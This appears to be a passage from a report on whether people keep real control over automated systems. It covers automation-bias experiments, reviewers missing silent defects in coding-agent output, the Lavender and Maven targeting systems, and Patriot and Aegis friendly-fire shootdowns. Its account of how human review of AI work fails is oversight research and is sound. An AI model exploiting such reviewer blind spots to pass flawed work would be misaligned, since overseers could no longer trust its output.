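### Slowing the machine to human speed

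One response is to slow machines down so that people can keep up. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. It also reaches its destination later, which is a drawback when the aim is to get there quickly, though going slowly may even help when the aim is to study the trees and rocks on the way.

Hepworth and colleagues object to tying machines to human speed, and their objection is strongest when the enemy sets the deadline. Slowing a ship's gun to an officer's pace could let an incoming missile sink the ship. In an attack on a parked convoy, the attacker's own plan may set the only deadline, so the commander can take another minute to check for an ambulance. Military competition makes this distinction less clear, because a convoy may drive away and an enemy with faster weapons may strike first. But this justifies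 speed only where a delay would cause a real loss, and an army should have to show that it would.

Waiting can also do harm, as the ambulance in San Francisco shows. The Waymo cars were already working at human speed when they stopped to wait for confirmation, and some of them stopped in the road. A machine that waits for people therefore needs a safe place to stop and enough people to answer it. Designers can limit the delay by slowing only the steps that nobody can undo. For instance, a drone could navigate at full speed and wait for a person's approval only before it fires.

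An organisation can also use fewer machines when it expects trouble. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Taxi companies can do this because their passengers can travel another way, but a navy facing a missile attack cannot, since the enemy decides whether to attack.

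## Is a person who approves a machine's recommendation in control?

Some autonomous components only gather information, rank it and recommend something, and a person formally decides. Doctors use such decision-support systems to read scans, pilots to handle faults in flight, and armies to choose targets. Nothing happens until the person agrees, but this power to refuse helps keep people in control only if they tend to refuse when the machine is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether they do.

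### Following a machine into error

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission). Omission errors resemble complacency in monitoring, but people make both kinds of error even when the correct information is on the screen.

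Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

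| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Pressing any button counted as noticing an unannounced event, so people without the aid may have responded correctly to fewer than 97 per cent of these events.

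The aid still improved the total score. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what the events are. No airline would accept this result if the ordinary events were radio calls and the others were engine fires.

The students followed the aid even though they thought, on average, that it was right only about 82 per cent of the time. The true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

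Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every recommendation or telling people that they must verify the advice. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The second crew members also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more.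 Still, an organisation that responds to criticism by adding a second signature or an on-screen reminder should not expect much improvement.

### Does knowing about AI help?

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

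How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

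People who change an answer may be correcting a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have little reason to stick to their first answer. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI advice, but not whether they rely on it too much.

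In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

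The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the cadets had only a label to go by. In an army, someone else writes that label, and an officer who trusts it depends on that person's honesty and on whether the tests resembled the present battle.

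The comparison does not prove that military training caused the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also identified more aircraft correctly during practice, 77 per cent against 52 per cent, although the gap in errors remained after adjusting for this. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which may reflect confidence in their first answer more than distrust of the machine.

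No participant had a commander demanding more targets. An experiment on individuals also cannot detect errors caused by an organisation's procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from operator bias.

### Checking without finding the fault

Participants in these experiments judged a single recommendation, but many people who work with AI agents now have to judge finished work that they did not produce. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed the check but did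 not do what the task required. The researchers explained in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers obtained usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Few of these failures were due to lack of effort, since participants did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero.

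Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 23 cases participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant, and in another four the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Participants repaired the defect in the remaining 26 cases and fixed two more defects by other routes.

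Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill in the programming language helped them catch defects, but experience with AI agents did not. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent.

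A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the older finding that reliable automation makes people check less.

The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and some were much harder to find than others, with success ranging from 8 to 75 per cent. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how many defects a professional would miss. The more useful finding is that neither a reviewer's activity nor their confidence shows that the review is working.

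Professionals also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Much of their oversight took place before the agent started, when they restricted what it could access, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, or that a quick look would reveal any problem.

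Some developers checked the agents' code more carefully than others. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly what the code did. Another had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit". Developers tended to trust agents most in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to spot a mistake.

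Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and what people say they do may differ from what they do. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. This is reasonable, and giving an agent small tasks with firm limits does give a person some control before it acts. But a person who relies on passed tests will miss a defect that causes no test to fail.

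### Choosing what the person sees

A recommendation also affects the decision before anyone reviews it, because the software selects the options. Suppose an army's software examines records of 10,000 men in a district and shows an officer the 50 it rates most likely to be fighters. She studies each file carefully and rejects ten. The software has already excluded the other 9,950 men, and she never sees their files. If one of them is a fighter, she cannot notice this error of omission, however carefully she reviews the 50.

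The list also means that she has to find grounds for letting a named man go, when she would otherwise have had to find grounds for suspecting someone. His file contains evidence that the software gathered because it pointed to him. If her superiors lower the score needed to appear on the list, she may receive 500 names the next day. Each will look much like the earlier ones, but the evidence will be weaker and she will have a tenth of the time for each.

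*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) gives a military example of how much depends on the selection criteria. A crude model might define a member of Hamas as a male of fighting age with a connection to somebody in its military, political or administrative apparatus. That would include many people who are not lawful targets. An officer who then confirmed that a listed person was male would learn almost nothing, because the model had already used that criterion.

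### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Their unnamed Israeli sources said, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The investigation put the system's accuracy at about 90 per cent, according to Fortune (2024). If both figures were right, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, though not everyone listed was necessarily attacked.

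In the best-known claim about the human check, a source in the investigation excerpted by Longreads (2024) said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The investigation also alleged that officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. Another source, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

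The Israeli military denies much of this. In its response to the Guardian, which also published the allegations, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, but the response does not address the 20 seconds.

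The two accounts agree that a tool compiles information about suspected militants and that a person approves the target. Elliott suggests that they differ because the military is describing how the process should work, while the sources are describing how it worked under pressure. This is plausible, since written rules often differ from practice, but it remains a hypothesis.

Elliott supports the claim about Lavender with the military's own figures for the pace of bombing. The Israeli air force reported striking 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them, and doubts that so few could have done it properly. That would give each target about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is short for a decision to bomb a building but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The 17 minutes are for a lawyer and the 20 seconds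 are for an intelligence officer, so the pace of bombing neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Some of the targets may also have been approved before the war, which would have left more time for the new ones.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that level. Elliott reports a compatible allegation by the unnamed sources that an intelligence unit widened the system's search criteria in the first weeks of the war. On either account, an officer could check each name conscientiously and still approve many people whom stricter criteria would have excluded.

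RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy as the systems' main purpose, but acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military itself confirms that the tool exists and that the pace of the bombing was fast. The 37,000 names, the near-total reliance and the 20 seconds remain allegations, and the 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own practice.

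### American targeting and the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 staff in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000.

US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March 2026, write that Maven gave senior commanders information to decide on in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, and by this account commanders still made the decisions.

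These figures measure speed and staffing, not how long commanders spent on each decision, how often they said no, or how many strikes hit the wrong target. Getting information faster could even give a commander more time to think, if the army does not use the time saved to attack more targets.

The reduction in staff deserves as much attention as the speed. In the ordinary air strike described earlier, control was spread over many people who each knew something about the target. Some of the 2,000 staff were presumably moving data between systems, and losing them did no harm. Others may have known a neighbourhood well enough to doubt a report. If software replaces both groups, the commander who approves its recommendation has fewer colleagues who might object.

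### What each side would have to show

Critics hold that human approval is often a formality. The experiments partly support them, since people regularly follow wrong advice when they could have known better. But a high approval rate would not prove the point, because even a careful reviewer should approve nearly everything a very accurate system recommends. Critics would need to show that reviewers also approve bad recommendations, for instance by counting how many known mistakes passed review. Records showing that reviewers spent less time than it takes to read the relevant facts would also be strong evidence.

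Defenders argue that machine advice combined with real review can reduce both error and civilian harm. A machine can bring together reports that a tired analyst would miss, and it does not want revenge. A source in Arab News said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October and that the machine "did it coldly". The source added that this made the work easier, which could mean that it became more impartial or that people became more willing to kill.

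Some testimony suggests that review can work. In a comment on Elliott's article, a former US military lawyer named Cox wrote that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews, and that on several occasions his objections had prevented a mistake that would have killed or injured civilians. He was describing the later years of the war in Afghanistan, when there was more time, and he did not say that software had proposed the targets. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, also says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets that machines proposed. These accounts suggest that reviewers do sometimes refuse targets, but judging the review would also require knowing whether they refused the right ones.

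Defenders would have to compare people using the system with people working without it, on similar targets and with realistic time for review. They would also have to count total harm, not just the error rate. Suppose an army without the software makes 100 strikes and 10 hit the wrong people. With the software, the error rate falls to 5 per cent, but the army finds enough targets for 500 strikes, so 25 hit the wrong people and more civilians die. The defenders could reply that the extra strikes shortened the war, but they would need evidence for that too.

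The person who approves the recommendations could do little about this result. She has some control over each strike, because she can stop a bad one if she has the time and information to recognise it. The people who set the selection criteria and the daily number of targets control how many recommendations she receives and how long she has for each, though they may never see the individual files.

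## What do mistaken shootdowns by air-defence systems show?

Air-defence crews have been accepting or vetoing a machine's choice of target since the 1980s, usually with far less time than an officer has to review a target list. Some crews have shot down airliners or aircraft from their own side. Official inquiries followed several of these accidents, so air defence has the longest public record of how people supervise an automated weapon in combat.

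### From radar contact to launch

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows each object in the sky as a *track*, a running record of position and movement. The computer uses the track's speed, location and electronic emissions to identify the object and classify it as friendly, hostile or unknown. The system also uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy, or its equipment may be broken.

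Patriot's crew sit in a control station and see objects only as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of Patriot's automatic mode by an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, where objects are far easier to misidentify. When Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because they had to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle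 each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in the mode.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

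As the pilot began his descent, Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The IFF query got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF) that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted IFF worked, but the Tornado's did not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's aircrew had checked their switches and had no reason to follow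 the procedure for a broken IFF.

The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crew had practised responding to generic threats but had not practised recognising false alarms.

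The inquiry judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A minute was therefore long enough to avoid the mistake, but only if the crew was willing to wait while an apparent missile flew towards them, and their training had given them no reason to do so.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, but no one was hurt. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. The battery had not fired. The pilot shot because of the radar lock alone, so the crew's power to withhold a launch did not prevent the attack.

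After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This precaution failed about a week after the F-16 incident. Interference between several Patriot radars working close together produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

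According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft while searching for a missile.

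Hawley gives no exact time for this decision, but says that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for anyone to ask the Air Force for permission. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The order was a mode error, like those that pilots make in cockpits, and it triggered the launch through a human step that commanders had added to prevent mistaken launches.

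### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three general shortfalls. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but it did not face one in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

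With these numbers, even a very accurate system is dangerous. A computer that recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in a month like that it would report nine real missiles and about nine false ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. The error rate is invented, and Patriot did better than this, but the example shows why crews should not have judged the reliability of a "hostile" label by the system's overall accuracy.

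The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful about what operators can do. He had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that the automatic mode would lead to trouble, which makes his diagnosis more credible than one made after the accidents. The Army still reduced both training and crew experience. After 2003 it taught operators how to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistake occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

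Ding puts more of the blame on procurement. Patriot's developers considered operators' views only near the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information. He is probably right about the missing IFF reply, which even a skilled crew could not have supplied. But the inquiry's finding about delay suggests that a crew who knew Patriot could misidentify aircraft in this way might not have shot down the Tornado.

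### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, a radar and weapon system for warships, can do nearly everything that Patriot can. Either system can leave identification to people, identify radar tracks itself, recommend targets, or fire unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught people to use these systems in opposite ways.

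The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in 1991 had encouraged trust in it. According to CSET, however, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the computer's mistake. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do so by itself, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

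The comparison shows that people can supervise similar technology in different ways, much as miners at the coal face could work in two ways with the same equipment. It does not show that the Navy's way is safer, and CSET does not claim that it is. Under the same Navy manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, so a naval officer who followed the manual might also have fired at the Tornado.

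### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They had about four minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before, and intelligence reports had suggested there might be an attack that weekend.

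The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators attributed this mainly to human error, including the crew's tendency to fit the evidence to the attack they expected.

Ding reports two other explanations, both about how Aegis presented its data. It displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling, so sailors in the middle of a battle had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued fiercely for a rate-of-change indicator during the system's design in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about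 the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude.

The track-number explanation is a later reconstruction and may be wrong, but it shows why accurate data is not enough. The crew also had to find the right figure and interpret it within four minutes.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier's group that night. Gettysburg's first missile destroyed that jet, but both aviators ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

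Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and sailors wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first reports of the engagement, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The responsible watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

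The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A helicopter landing also reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launch. The investigators judged that the captain was wrong to fire given the information he had, but that people at several levels could have prevented it.

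The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but omits the faulty equipment. A Navy officer told The War Zone that software problems affecting IFF existed across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. More joint training would have helped the crew but would not have repaired the IFF.

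In both naval cases, the crew made the decision to fire rather than leaving it to an automatic mode. The Vincennes crew disregarded or misread what Aegis showed, while the Gettysburg crew relied on a broken identification system. The Navy's preference for human decisions did not protect its sailors from trusting automation too much, because they still depended on automated equipment to identify aircraft.

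### A norm built from small steps

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems. It also examines accidents involving four systems: Patriot, Aegis, and the two that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems with such features, so habits formed in using them could spread widely.

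Bode and Watts claim that armed forces have gradually given machines more tasks and left operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". No government announced this as a policy. Each step seemed acceptable because it was small, and together they made a reduced human role seem normal. Bode and Watts worry that this unspoken standard will undermine the UN talks on meaningful human control, since diplomats might treat existing practice as proof that control is adequate. They argue that an operator needs to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and be able to question its choice of target, and they want international law to require all of this.

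Patriot's history partly fits the claim. Official guidance went from forbidding the automatic mode in 1984 to making it the default in 2002, after an upgrade against ballistic missiles and a war that seemed to justify it. But the Army and Air Force reacted when the results became unacceptable. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. Bode and Watts acknowledge that practices have changed, but see no deeper reconsideration of whether to add more automation. Their catalogue is better evidence of how much machines now do than of what officials consider appropriate, especially if nobody states the supposed norm.

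They also regard control at the moment of use as decisive. The Tornado shootdown is a difficult case for this view, because narrower classification criteria might have prevented the launch even if the crew had performed no better, and engineers would have had to set those criteria before the battle.

### The lives these systems save

The main reply to critics is that people would be too slow without automation, and that others would die as a result. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. In the 1991 war, by contrast, a timing error in Patriot's software allowed an Iraqi Scud missile to hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers.

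Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation. Restricting the system also carries risks. After the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire in 2003, the system was effectively out of the war, and Hawley calls it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

This is a good argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles during a heavy attack. It gives little support to the way Patriot worked in Iraq, where nine missiles came in a month and most of the objects in the sky were friendly. It also does not justify the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which endangered aircraft without helping to stop Scuds. An army can fire quickly at ballistic missiles and still require more evidence before firing at other targets.

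### What a handful of cases can prove

It is sometimes unclear whether an accident belongs in this record. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences without specifying a weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Patriot missile as the likely cause. But according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, officials familiar with the initial findings suspected that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. If they are right, the case is not evidence about ground-based automation.

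Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the military attributed the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. In 1994, American fighter crews mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). A fair judgement of automated air defence would have to compare its mistakes with those of fighter crews.

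The rate of mistaken shootdowns by Patriot in 2003 depends on what one counts. Hawley gives two in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding gives three in 12, or 25 per cent, because he includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at. If one counts the 41,000 sorties instead of engagements, two shootdowns is a rate of about one in 20,000. The number of engagements is also very small. If the 11 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mistakes would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

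Comparing the Army with the Navy is harder still. The Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people. The Navy's two Aegis accidents were 36 years apart but killed 290. Which service did worse depends on whether they are judged by accidents or deaths, and neither measure adjusts for how many aircraft and missiles the crews faced. The cases therefore cannot show that one doctrine is safer, or that automatic engagement causes more mistakes than manual engagement.

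Mistaken shootdowns can refute general assurances, since one counterexample is enough. The Tornado, Vincennes and Gettysburg cases show that a human decision to fire does not guarantee a correct identification, even when the crew followed their rules or the computer had accurate data. Inquiries into shootdowns can also identify defects, such as missing codes or a display that does not show rate of climb, that an armed force can correct without knowing how often they cause accidents.

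To estimate how well supervision works, researchers would need a record of every track that a system labelled hostile, what the crew did, and what the object turned out to be. The record would have to include false alarms that crews caught and shots that missed. Hawley heard anecdotes of Patriot close calls in 1991, but these aren't enough to calculate a rate.

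## How do organisations lose control gradually?

Organisations often lose control through conditions that build up slowly and that no single person creates. Before the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, its identification system had been failing for weeks and its crew had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent this gradual loss of control.

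### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems. His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their lines closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

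Perrow called some accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He thought they follow from two properties. One is complex interaction, which means parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see. The other is tight coupling, which means trouble in one part reaches the next quickly, with little slack to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely does quick damage to another. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected failures to combine there sooner or later.

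Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow a set procedure immediately. He doubted that one organisation could do both, and he wanted society to abandon nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. A carrier is strictly hierarchical in quiet periods. During busy flight operations, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew trains constantly, several people check the same things, and officers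 reward those who admit mistakes. In an often-told story in this field, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, the ship diverted its aircraft until the crew found it, and the sailor received a commendation.

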